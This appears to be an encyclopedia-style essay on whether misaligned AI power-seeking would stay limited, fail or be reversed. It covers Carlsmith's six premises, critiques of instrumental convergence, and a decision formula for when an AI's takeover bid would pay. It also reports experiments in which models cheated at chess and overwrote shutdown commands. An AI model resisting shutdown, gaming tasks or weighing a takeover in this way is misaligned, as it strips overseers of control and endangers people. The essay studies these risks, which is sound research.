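# Whether AI Power-Seeking Would Stay Limited, Fail or Be Reversed

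## From harmful power-seeking to permanent loss of human control

A misaligned AI is one with aims that its developers did not intend and would reject. Power-seeking means trying to gain or keep things that are useful for many ends, such as money, computing power, access to other machines and influence over people. Several philosophers and AI researchers have argued that a capable enough misaligned AI would seek power at humans' expense, and that humanity could permanently lose control of its future as a result. A common objection is that less severe outcomes are more likely. The AI might want little power or fail to get much, people might catch it in time or take back what it took, or the AI and humans might end up sharing power.

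Misalignment alone is a weak condition. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) notes that a system would be misaligned if it valued people drinking green tea slightly too much. Some writers apply the word to an AI's goals and others to its behaviour. Joseph Carlsmith (2022), then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applies it to behaviour in his lecture *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*. He compares a misaligned AI to an employee who skilfully steals the firm's money, as opposed to one who gives a bad presentation for lack of skill.

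A harmful AI system need not seek power. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that runs the electrical grid for two towns and, in certain storms, sends all the electricity to one of them. People in the other town may suffer badly, but the system doesn't resist when engineers switch it off. If it did resist, or broke into outside computers to plan its electricity deliveries better, it would be seeking power.

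Carlsmith and others expect many misaligned systems to go that far, because power helps with almost any aim and a system that plans ahead can work this out. This idea is usually called instrumental convergence. It is also why they treat AI differently from other dangerous technologies. Radioactive contamination spreads after a meltdown, but it does not try to spread or resist cleanup.

### The six premises

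In 2021 Carlsmith set the worry out as six premises about the years to 2070. Each one assumes that those before it are true.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which bring real power (science, hacking and persuasion, for instance), that make plans towards goals, and that understand what gaining power would do for them.
2. There are strong incentives to build such systems.
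3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended, high-impact ways, collectively causing more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars.
5. Some of this power-seeking scales, in aggregate, to the point of permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity.
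6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

The dispute over lesser outcomes is mostly about the gap between premises 4 and 5. Premise 4 already describes a disaster. Its trillion-dollar threshold is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and a sixteenth of the $16 trillion that the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated as the cost of Covid-19 to the United States. The threshold covers the combined damage from all misaligned systems, so many of them could reach it through years of theft and sabotage, without any single great catastrophe. But human governments stayed in charge through both the hurricane and the pandemic. In his lecture, Carlsmith called full disempowerment "an extra step", and the size of that step depends on three phrases in premise 5.

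The words "in aggregate" make the premise easier to satisfy, because no single AI has to rule the world. Humans could collectively lose out to many misaligned systems that compete with one another, even if none of them is dominant. Carlsmith compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who have almost no say in what happens to the Earth even though no one person or institution rules it. Showing that rival AIs would hold one another in check therefore doesn't show that they would leave humans any power.

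The word "permanently" makes premise 5 much harder to satisfy. An AI that ruled for twenty years and then lost control would not satisfy it, whatever the AI did in those years. Humans could also regain control without a revolt. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales describes an AI that controls people while it can use their labour or has reason to fear their interference, then becomes so capable that neither matters and leaves them alone.

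"Nearly all" describes how widespread the loss of influence must be. An AI takeover of one country, or even half the world, would not be enough, but theouctome would still qualify if a few people kept some influence while everyone else lost theirs. The premise does not require anyone to die, because people can lose all their influence while still alive. It does require AI systems to seek power to what Thorstad calls a catastrophic degree, which goes well beyond finding power useful.

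### What the 2021 figures imply

Carlsmith gave the six premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, and asked readers to hold the numbers lightly. Since each is conditional on the earlier premises, they multiply. The first four give the chance of high-impact power-seeking by 2070:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 0.135, or about 13.5%.

With premise 5 at 40%, the chance that the power-seeking scales to total disempowerment is 0.135 × 0.40, or about 5.4%. The chance that it does great harm but falls short of that is 0.135 × 0.60, or about 8.1%. Multiplying the 5.4% by the 95% for premise 6 gives his overall estimate of roughly 5% for existential catastrophe.

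His own figures therefore put the odds at three to two in favor of the lesser outcomes over total disempowerment. Someone who objects only that the lesser outcomes are likelier agrees with him. The remaining dispute is about how much likelier they are and how safe they would be. The ratio depends only on premise 5, so raising the 65% for premise 1, which a reader may now think is too low, would increase the probability of both outcomes by the same factor and leave the ratio unchanged.

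Other forecasters have estimated the ratio very differently. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, reported forecasts on his premises that the company Good Judgment gathered from superforecasters, people it selects for their record of accurate predictions. They gave the first three premises 80%, 90% and 58%, all higher than his own figures. They gave 25% for high-impact power-seeking and only 5% for its scaling to total disempowerment.

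| Outcome by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Premises 1 to 3 all true | 20.8% | 41.8% |
| High-impact power-seeking | 13.5% | 10.4% |
| High-impact power-seeking that falls short of total disempowerment | 8.1% | 9.9% |
| High-impact power-seeking that scales to total disempowerment | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Ratio of falling short to total disempowerment | 3 to 2 | 19 to 1 |

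The two columns give similar chances of a trillion-dollar failure that stops short of permanent loss of human control, but differ tenfold on the chance of one that leads to it. Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the lower figures, partly because the superforecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him and partly because their record on long-range questions is less proven. The superforecasters' estimates for the six premises also multiply to about 0.2% for existential catastrophe, while their overall estimate was 1%. People who estimate a long chain step by step may not fully assume that the earlier steps have happened, so the 19 to 1 figure is probably less reliable than it looks.

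Individual reviewers of the six premises gave an even wider range of estimates. Thorstad put premise 5 at 0.5%. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put it at 95%, or odds of 19 to 1 in favor, so not everyone agrees that the lesser outcomes are more likely.

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to above 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises. The effect on the ratio of falling short to total disempowerment depends on which premises account for the increase. If it came entirely from the first four, the ratio stays at three to two. If it came entirely from premise 5, the probability of that premise would have to rise from 40% to at least 78%, making total disempowerment more than three times as likely as falling short.

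The 8.1% is also less comforting than "lesser outcomes" suggests, because every case in it includes, by definition, more than $1 trillion of damage. The premises also have a deadline, so if AI systems did great harm in the 2060s but disempowered humanity only in 2075, that case would be counted in the 8.1%. Carlsmith noted that later dates would raise his estimates.

### Ways of falling short

Suppose an AI that trades for an investment fund begins moving money into accounts only it controls. Its power-seeking could stop before total human disempowerment in at least five ways.

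The AI may have limited aims, in which case it would take what its task requires and have no use for more. Bales notes that a system with a narrow enough goal would have little concern for the broad shape of civilisation.

An AI may seek a great deal of power but make only local gains because it cannot extend them. Rival AI systems compete for the same money, banks have good security, and whatever the AI tries to build with its funds takes factories, workers and years of trial and error.

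People may notice what the AI is doing and correct it, which means stopping it from gaining or keeping the power it seeks. This is much harder in some cases than in others. A laboratory that spots an AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut it down, but an AI that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world might be very difficult to remove. Carlsmith expected weaker systems to provide early warnings like the wallet attempt, but he doubted that the warnings would be enough.

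Reversal means that humans take back money, machines or territory the AI has already taken. It comes later than correction, and the timing matters because an AI that has resources can use them to defend itself.

Humans may instead find that they cannot remove the AI, or that removing it would require too great a sacrifice, and settle for sharing power with it. Carlsmith mentions this possibility briefly and without much hope, because he thinks a world that reached that point would already be in serious trouble.

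These outcomes differ in who ends up with power. A complete correction or reversal leaves the AI with none of the power it gained, but an AI with limited aims, limited reach or an agreed share of power keeps its gains, and people have to live with that. The categories can overlap, as when an AI that cannot gain more power agrees to a settlement.

These cases do not all belong in the 8.1% either. A correction early enough to prevent the trillion dollars of damage makes premise 4 false. On Carlsmith's 2021 figures, the chance that the first three premises hold but no high-impact power-seeking follows by 2070 is 0.208 × 0.35, or about 7.3%. An objector can fairly add that share to the lesser outcomes. Total disempowerment then makes up about a quarter of the 20.8% in which the first three premises hold.

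### What humans would lose

"Disempowerment" can mean several things, and Bales begins by distinguishing power over people, which is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not, from power to do things, which is the ability to act and achieve one's aims. Instrumental convergence concerns the second kind, which one party can gain without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer grows rich while everyone else grows healthier. So even if AI systems have gained power, concluding that humans have been disempowered takes a further argument about how the systems gained it or what they do with it.

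Bales distinguishes three forms that the loss could take:

- Domination, in which AI systems have illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach who directs the players with their consent and for their benefit has power over them but does not dominate them.
- Incapacitation, in which people lose the capacity to build flourishing lives, because they cannot get food and shelter, for instance, or form relationships.
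- Disenfranchisement, in which humans lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

One of Bales's examples shows how these come apart. Humans keep most of the Earth's resources and run a thriving society there, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. People on Earth eat well, raise families and govern themselves. They are not incapacitated, and as long as the AI systems leave them alone nobody is actively dominating them. But they have no say in almost everything that civilisation as a whole goes on to do, and in that sense they are disenfranchised. (Some philosophers hold that the mere ability to control others arbitrarily is domination, even if nobody uses it. On that stricter view the people in the example might well count as dominated too, unless they had some means of holding the AI systems off.)

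The outcome in premise 5 is closest to the permanent disenfranchisement of nearly everyone. Bales thinks that predicting the most radical forms of disempowerment requires very strong assumptions about the aims and abilities of AI systems, and that the existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative. People could be totally disempowered and still live comfortably under AI. That possibility is relevant to premise 6, the claim that such a future would be an existential catastrophe, but it is no reason to reject premise 5. The superforecasters gave premise 6 a probability of 40%, while Carlsmith gave it 95%. Carlsmith attributes the gap largely to ethics rather than forecasting.

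## The view that misaligned AI would want only limited power

An AI with limited aims would stop short of total disempowerment even if nobody noticed or could resist what it was doing. Limited aims are therefore the most reassuring of the lesser outcomes, if there is good reason to expect them. The case for expecting them is that many goals give a system no use for great power, and that even useful power may take too much effort or be too risky to acquire.

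### Narrow and broad goals

Bales explains the difference between narrow and broad goals with a stock-trading system. The system has a narrow goal if it aims to advise, within the next minute, on whether to make a particular trade, and a broad goal if it aims to make as much money as possible, with no limits on when or how. Control of a government would be useless for the narrow goal, because the minute would end before the system could use that power. More power would always help with the broad goal, and a plan that took decades could be worth starting.

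A goal can be broad in its time span, its scale, or the degree of certainty the system seeks. A system might want only ten thousand dollars but care about keeping it safe for a century. Another might want one small thing by tomorrow but go to great lengths to raise its chance of getting it from 99.99% to 99.999%. Bales calls a goal narrow only if the system ignores such tiny gains in probability, so a goal that sounds modest may not count as narrow.

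The breadth of an AI's ambitions also affects how people would live once it had power over them. An AI with unbounded ambitions would have reason to get as much work out of people as possible and treat even minor interference as a threat. A less ambitious one might pay people for their work and keep them away from a few dangerous technologies, much as governments already do.

Developers have commercial reasons to build systems for short tasks. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith says he knows of no strong argument that AI with a truly unlimited time horizon would be more useful to its buyers. An AI with ten minutes to finish a piece of code may not have time to break into other computers and use them, even if the extra computing power would help. But customers will also want AI that helps a company grow over five years or manages a retirement portfolio. A long horizon could also arise by accident,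 for example if a system trained to be harmless came to care about preventing harm in the distant future.

A takeover could serve an AI's goals only if their time horizon is longer than the time it needs to gain power and use it. A five-year horizon may be too short for a system that would need twenty years, but long enough for a much more capable one. Bales thinks it is an open empirical question whether AI systems will develop broad goals. He guesses that they won't seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to act against the risk.

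### Why useful power may not be worth taking

Thorstad argues that defenders of instrumental convergence, an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom did most to popularise, run together claims of very different strength:

- Goal Realization: things such as money and power would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
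- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power, with existentially catastrophic results.

Thorstad accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An agent with several goals won't necessarily sacrifice the others for one of them. Most people who want a salary don't want to rule the world, and wouldn't even if they had a better chance of succeeding. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states. A state may seek power without trying to destroy every competitor, since it may care at least a little about people elsewhere.

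Scruples hold the agent back in these examples, but a misaligned AI might not have any. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to a book by the AI risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, attributes the danger to indifference rather than malice. An AI that cared nothing for people would have no moral reason to leave the bank alone.

Thorstad replies that ordinary misalignment doesn't imply indifference on that scale. The AI would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value something else so highly that it outweighed that harm. He finds the standard examples unconvincing. In one, developers rewarded an agent for having few visibly dry tomatoes, and it put a bucket over its head so that it saw none. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting the keys and ignoring the chests. These were very simple systems,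 and Thorstad expects language models to make such mistakes less often because they understand instructions and ordinary morality much better. He asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

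That answer is weak evidence. A model can know what people consider right without being motivated by it, and a model that wanted to disempower people would have good reason to give the same answer. Thorstad himself notes that such a model would gain nothing by announcing its plans.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gives a reason why an AI might not seek power even if it had no moral scruples. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he isn't trying to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and would quite likely fail. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on what one must give up to try, how likely one is to succeed, what would happen if one failed and what the alternatives are. An AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to hoard resources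 first, since that would only delay the milk.

Some people have told Gallow that these costs would be much lower for a superintelligence. He replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the costs low assumes something about what the AI wants. This is only partly convincing, because delay and the risk of failure are costs for most goals, and a more capable agent can usually reduce both, whatever it wants.

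### What the mathematics predicts

Gallow also asks what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. He finds that the agent would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires in many decisions, and towards choices that give it more options later.

The last of these tendencies can be strong. Suppose that an agent is shown ten prizes, one a day, and each day must take that day's prize or wait for the next. If its preferences are random, the first prize is its favourite only one time in ten, so nine times in ten it will wait. Gallow shows that this tendency isn't a desire for power, or even for survival. Suppose the agent must instead choose between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette. If it survives the round, it faces the same choice again. Because playing can lead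 to more choices, an agent with random desires is more likely to play. He concludes that the three tendencies at best weakly support the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

Even the claim that an AI would tend to preserve its current goals is disputed. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, a rational AI need not resist people's attempts to change them.

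In a better-known mathematical argument, the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that "most" reward functions in a certain class of simple environments favour keeping options open. "Most" here refers to the different ways of shuffling any given set of rewards among the states. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, while the other choices lead to many states, so more of the shuffles favour one of those states than favour shutdown. They inferred that such agents would tend to avoid shutdown, and conjectured that the agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

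Thorstad tests this reasoning with an example he calls Dreamland. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. The same counting implies that most agents would go to Dreamland and stay there. Either this is right and engineers have an easy way to neutralise a dangerous AI, or a clever agent would see that Dreamland amounts to shutdown, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

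Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would describe a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Training doesn't assign values by shuffling either. The theorem and Gallow's results both start from random desires, so neither shows what goals training will produce. This weakens the theorem as a prediction and equally limits any comfort from Gallow's results.

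*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) partly defends the claim that power is useful for most goals. Tarsney proves a version of it for agents with randomly generated goals, but he also proves that no such notion of power can rank every pair of options. If one path makes an agent rich and another makes it famous, which gives it more power may depend on what it wants to do. In such cases the theory makes no prediction until someone specifies the goal. Absolute power is useful for any goal, because an agent that could bring about any outcome could bring about the one it prefers. Tarsney therefore thinks the theory predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, so on his account the case for expecting restraint is weakest for the most dangerous systems.

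### When a takeover bid would pay

The costs and risks can be put into a single condition. Suppose an AI must choose between making a takeover bid and cooperating, which here means carrying on with the work that people give it. Let W be the value it places on winning, L the value it places on losing, C the value it places on cooperating, and p the chance that the bid succeeds. On average the bid is worth p × W + (1 − p) × L to the AI, so it beats cooperation when

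p × W + (1 − p) × L > C.

Subtracting L from both sides and dividing by W − L gives

p > (C − L) / (W − L).

If W is 1 and L is 0, the threshold is C. An easily satisfied system might get 95% of what it could ever want by cooperating. Its C is then 0.95, so it will make a bid for power only if the chance of success is above 95%. An ambitious system that wants to fill the galaxy with paperclips may expect people to allow it almost none of what it wants. If its C is 0.01, any chance above 1% is enough. The two systems could be equally intelligent, and both could be misaligned.

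Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) breaks the decision down in almost the same way. His non-takeover satisfaction is C, ambition corresponds to W, and failed-takeover aversion determines how low L is. He adds inhibition, which lowers W and is how much the AI dislikes what it would have to do to take over, such as lying or killing.

His 2025 essay applies the idea to an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would have to flee abroad under a false name, she dislikes lying and stealing, and she fears getting caught. According to the formula, she stays honest as long as she values her ordinary life more than the average of the values she places on success and failure.

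The table works through some further cases with invented numbers.

| System and choice | W | C | L | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easily satisfied, takeover bid | 1 | 0.95 | 0 | over 95% |
| The same, with an inhibition that costs it 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0 | no chance is high enough |
| Easily satisfied, but losing would cost it little | 1 | 0.95 | 0.9 | over 50% |
| Modest goal, but it expects people to shut it down first | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | over 5% |
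| Easily satisfied, theft of some computing power | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 | over 33% |
| Ambitious, takeover bid | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | over 1% |
| The same, with an inhibition that costs it 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0 | over 1.1% |

A mild dislike of lying or killing is enough to stop an easily satisfied AI system from attempting a takeover, but it has almost no effect on an ambitious one. Training that instils fairly crude inhibitions could therefore work well on systems that want little but badly on more ambitious ones.

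A modest goal doesn't guarantee a high C. An AI that only wants to finish a small project may stand to lose everything it cares about if people shut it down first, which would give it nearly as much reason to gamble as an ambitious AI has.

An easily satisfied AI may also steal. Carlsmith points out that his framework covers smaller acts as well as takeovers, and a small theft is much less risky for the AI than a takeover attempt. Limited aims make total disempowerment less likely, but they don't rule out lesser power-seeking.

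W depends on the kind of takeover available. Carlsmith compares being handed a flourishing kingdom with having to destroy it in a nuclear war to rule it. Someone who would gladly accept the first might not want the second. W also depends on the AI's other goals. Carlsmith imagines a person who wants to spend the coming week with their family and also to make one paperclip. Taking over the world would let them check the paperclip repeatedly, but only after a month away from home, so they stay with their family and accept slightly less certainty about the paperclip.

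People disagree widely about C. In a comment on the framework, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that an AI with alien goals could sell its services, grow rich lawfully and buy a gargantuan number of paperclips. War is wasteful and may end in defeat, so even a little aversion to risk would favour trade. Another commenter put the value of cooperation to such systems close to zero, expecting their values to have almost nothing in common with ours. Barnett's argument works best for an AI that gains less and less from each extra paperclip. If it values each one equally, even a very large lawful fortune may be tiny compared with what it could make from the resources of a galaxy, though a low enough chance of winning would still deter it. (Humans might also raise C by offering AI systems deals.)

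### Modest goals and the search for certainty

Bostrom argues that modest goals aren't necessarily safe, because an agent can always become more certain that it has achieved them. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of a chapter of his 2014 book, gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it always values checking that there really are ten more than stopping. More computers would let it do more checks, and more factories would let it make spares, so it could seek resources endlessly even with such a small goal.

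The formula shows when this would lead to a takeover. Suppose an AI wants a single paperclip and is 99.9% sure that it has one. If certainty is worth 1 to the AI and losing the paperclip is worth 0, cooperation is worth 0.999. A takeover bid with a 1% risk that someone shuts the AI down and destroys the paperclip is worth 0.99, so the AI does better to cooperate. Carlsmith uses the same 1% risk to make the plan look unappealing. Bostrom's argument works only if the risk of failure is smaller than the AI's remaining doubt about its paperclip, which here is 0.1%.

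A satisficer might seem to avoid the problem because it accepts any outcome that is good enough, whereas a maximiser looks for the best one. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) describes a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips on average. Once it is 90% sure it has made ten, it has met its target and can stop.

But an agent of this kind is indifferent between any two plans that both reach the target. Suppose one plan is certain to produce twenty paperclips, while another has a 90% chance of producing an astronomical number and a 10% chance of producing none. Both average more than nine, so the agent's choice depends on how it breaks ties, perhaps by taking the first plan it finds. One commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that a satisficer would make modest requests because they provoke less opposition, but this gives it a reason to be modest only if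 opposition could keep a more extreme plan below the target.

Armstrong himself worries that a satisficer would turn itself into a maximiser. A maximiser with the same goal achieves it at least as well, so if the agent can easily rewrite itself, doing so may be the simplest way to reach its target. Another commenter illustrated this with a game show. Sally the satisficer wants at least nine paperclips on average. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, she can take nine or refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so before the toss she can expect an average of only 8.5. She can reach her target only by becoming a maximiser before the toss, because she would then hold out for ten and average nine.

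Critics in the same discussion replied that this depends on how one defines satisficing. If the agent gains nothing from any paperclip beyond the ninth, it has no reason to change. But it is then a maximiser with a capped goal, and it still has a reason to keep checking that it really has nine. A target set on the average result does let the agent stop, but it doesn't determine which of the good-enough plans the agent chooses, so neither version is safe merely because the goal is small.

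Researchers have tried to design agents that avoid both problems. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) sets out an algorithm that aims for a range rather than a minimum. If the agent's chosen action would take the expected total outside the range, the algorithm randomly picks between that action and one that shifts the total in the opposite direction. With a range of nine to eleven paperclips, for example, the agent could choose with equal odds between an action expected to yield fourteen and one expected to yield six, for an average of ten. Such an agent avoids maximising in more situations than a satisficer would. But developers would have to succeed in building this design into the system, and a misaligned AI is by definition one whose aims they failed to set as they intended.

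### If takeover were easy, or many systems acted at once

Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI takeover relied heavily on the assumption that some AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. If the AI is almost certain to succeed, it hardly needs to consider what happens if it loses. With many routes available, it can probably find one that avoids whatever it dislikes doing. Winning then only has to be slightly better than cooperating to justify an attempt. Even the easily satisfied system with a C of 0.95 would try to take over if it had a 99% chance of success. Without that assumption, Carlsmith finds the case for expecting an attempt much less clear, because it depends on the details of what the AI wants and what it risks.

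Bales similarly concedes that if seizing control were easy enough, it might be the simplest way to achieve even a narrow goal. He imagines a group of AI systems signing a binding contract to take control together and then serve the goals of every member. Each system might want something small, and signing might be the easiest way to get it. He notes that this assumes a great deal about how powerful the systems are and how well they can coordinate. Limited aims therefore offer less protection as AI becomes more capable relative to the people and institutions that could stop it.

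Bales also concedes that people could lose power without a planned takeover, because many systems with narrow goals might each use a little power over them and the effects could add up. For example, thousands of systems might set prices, screen job applicants and lobby officials, each with a target for the current quarter and each replaced by a similar system when the quarter ends. None would have goals for the long-term future, yet together they might leave people with less and less influence over it. Bales says that systems that coordinate may sometimes act like a single system with a broad goal. He doesn't pursue the question further, because predicting how so many systems would interact would require a separate study. But premise 5 concerns the combined effect of AI power-seeking, so showing that each system seeks only a little power is not enough to refute it.

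### How far-reaching the goals of trained models are

Experiments have so far provided little evidence about whether trained models have broad goals. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on AI scheming, describes two kinds of test that researchers have used to measure power-seeking. In one, AI agents played chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. They occasionally cheated by changing the board position in their favour, especially when the researchers had told them they could not win by normal play. In the other, models received an instruction to shut themselves down partway through a series of maths problems. Some overwrote the shutdown command, in some cases despite an explicit instruction not to.

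Both results are worrying for anyone who relies on AI to follow rules, but both are consistent with narrow goals, because changing the board helps to win that game and staying switched on helps to finish those problems. Thorstad similarly argues that an AI bent on disempowering people would probably resist shutdown, but that resistance alone doesn't show that an AI wants to disempower anyone. He adds that no known case of a model learning the wrong goal is nearly as severe as a catastrophe would require.

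The tests can't rule out broad goals either, because a system with long-term ambitions might also cheat at chess or refuse to stop. A more informative experiment would offer a model a resource that was useless for its current task but valuable afterwards, and record whether the model took it. Even then, a model might decline only because it expected to be caught. The absence of takeover bids so far is inconclusive for the same reason. An ambitious system with a C of 0.01 would still cooperate if it estimated its chance of winning at below 1%, and until that estimate rises it may behave just like a system with very limited goals.

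## The view that rivals and bottlenecks would keep an AI's gains local

An AI with unlimited ambitions may still lack the means to fulfil them. Some critics of the six premises think an AI could well gain control of a company, a computer network or perhaps even a country, and still have very little chance of controlling the world. Premise 5 requires success on a global scale.

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the report that contains the premises, grants much of this. Whether an AI gets the power it seeks depends on the resistance it meets as well as its abilities, and a world with such systems would probably have better defences than the world of 2021, some of them run by AI. Carlsmith also warns against assuming that an AI that outperforms humans can do anything physically possible. He adds that an AI that plans well is less likely to make attempts that would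 probably fail. If such an AI takes over a company and stops there, it may have misjudged its chances, wanted the company for its own sake, or decided to wait for a better moment.

### What it would take to expand

Carlsmith lists what a power-seeking AI would need or find useful. For most items on the list, having enough in one place does not guarantee having enough everywhere.

An AI that controls a company's computers may also control the logs that would show what it has done. To expand, it has to deal with banks, suppliers and governments that keep their own records. Suppose each outside organisation has a 5% chance of noticing something wrong, independently of the others. The chance that fifty of them all miss it is 0.95^50, or about 8%. But if all fifty used the same monitoring software, so that they either all noticed or all missed it, the chance that they all miss it would be 95%.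 Carlsmith points out that some research and manufacturing needs large, conspicuous facilities, though an AI with enough human supporters might at some point not need to hide.

Extra computing power would let the AI run more copies of itself or train new systems. Breaking into one network gives it only the computers on that network, and the next network may have different software and better security. It could rent machines, but it would have to compete with paying customers for them. Making its own chips would be even slower, since a chip factory costs billions of dollars. Carlsmith notes that if training the AI took enormous resources, training a better version could take even more.

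Money moves across borders more easily than most of these things. An AI could get it by stealing, investing or selling services. How much it can get depends on where it starts and whom it competes with, and money buys only what others are willing to sell. Enough money to make an AI the richest customer of every laboratory in a city would not buy it a national army.

An AI can control an automated factory much more easily than one that needs workers at every stage. Its direct control therefore ends roughly where automation does, which varies by industry and country. Beyond that point it needs people to cooperate, and it could pay, persuade or threaten them, or make them promises. This may be easy inside a captured company, because employees already follow emailed instructions. People elsewhere have other employers and loyalties, and some of them have the job of stopping the AI.

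New technology could get round several of these obstacles, but developing it may take laboratories, skilled workers and physical experiments that faster thinking can't speed up. Technology is also the clearest exception to the idea that local gains stay local. A new weapon developed in one laboratory can threaten people everywhere, and once the AI has developed it, there may be no further bottleneck to limit its reach.

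### Better than any person, or better than any organisation

Premise 1 is about systems that outperform the best humans at certain tasks. Carlsmith stresses that an AI could beat the best individual workers by a wide margin and still lose to the best groups of humans equipped with the best available technology. A system that is a better hacker than any living person might face a security company with hundreds of specialists, years of records on past attacks and AI tools of its own.

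The AI might not be alone either. Carlsmith notes that copies of one system might share information and coordinate much better than human groups do. The fair comparison is therefore between many copies of the AI and many people with AI tools. If people rely mostly on those tools for defense, the outcome depends less on how clever the people are than on how good and trustworthy the tools are.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject the view that it is something like a separate species. They distinguish a system's capability, or what it can do, from its power, or how much it can change the world around it. A commentary, *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, argues that one of the essay's diagrams shows the main disagreement.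 People who fear superintelligence tend to treat more capable models as more powerful almost by definition, so they look for ways to keep control of them. Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions, incentives and regulation can keep a capable model from becoming a powerful one.

(Carlsmith cites a similar distinction by the researcher Eric Drexler, between "supercapabilities" and "superpowers".)

A brilliant trading system with no access to a bank account has capability but no power. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends several ways to keep capable systems from gaining power, none of which depends on the system having good goals. They include monitoring, fail-safes and the security principle of "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access its task requires.

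Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They also argue that human ability depends more on tools, including AI, than on biology. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They think few real-world tasks resemble chess, where sheer computation gives the machine a decisive advantage. The blogger Scott Alexander objected that evolution had no reason to make humans as good at forecasting as anything could be. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that their claim was about trained teams and their tools.

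Even if they are right about forecasting and persuasion, an AI could gain power in other ways. Breaking into computers or designing new materials may be more like chess. Their distinction also doesn't show that capability and power will stay separate, because people have strong reasons to give capable systems power. Carlsmith imagines that scientists breed chimpanzees far cleverer than humans, who will design vaccines and win elections for anyone who offers them enough food and entertainment. The chimps begin in a laboratory with no power. But during a pandemic the pressure to use them would be intense, and a politician who refused their help would lose to one who accepted it. The chimps could gain a great deal of influence without escaping or deceiving anyone.

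In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defended the framework as correct unless there is some discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems. The 2025 guide was firmer, saying that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence because the outside bottlenecks would remain. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation to study these bottlenecks in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects on society more than technical progress does.

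Their evidence is mostly about how fast people adopt useful technology, which is only partly relevant to an AI seizing power. A hospital may take years to approve a new AI system, but an intruder doesn't need approval. Slow organisations can also be slow to install defences. The physical bottlenecks are a better reason to expect an AI's gains to stay local, because they apply whether or not the AI has permission.

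### Rivals that push back

A growing AI would also face opponents. In *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, made this the main point of his review of Carlsmith's report. He sees human society as a collection of badly behaved agents that keep one another in check by competing. His main example is China, which he describes as a misaligned and probably power-seeking agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. He worries about China but thinks other states constrain it. He also says that Amazon has enormous power and aims that differ from those of humanity as a whole, yet society still directs it more or less towards useful ends.

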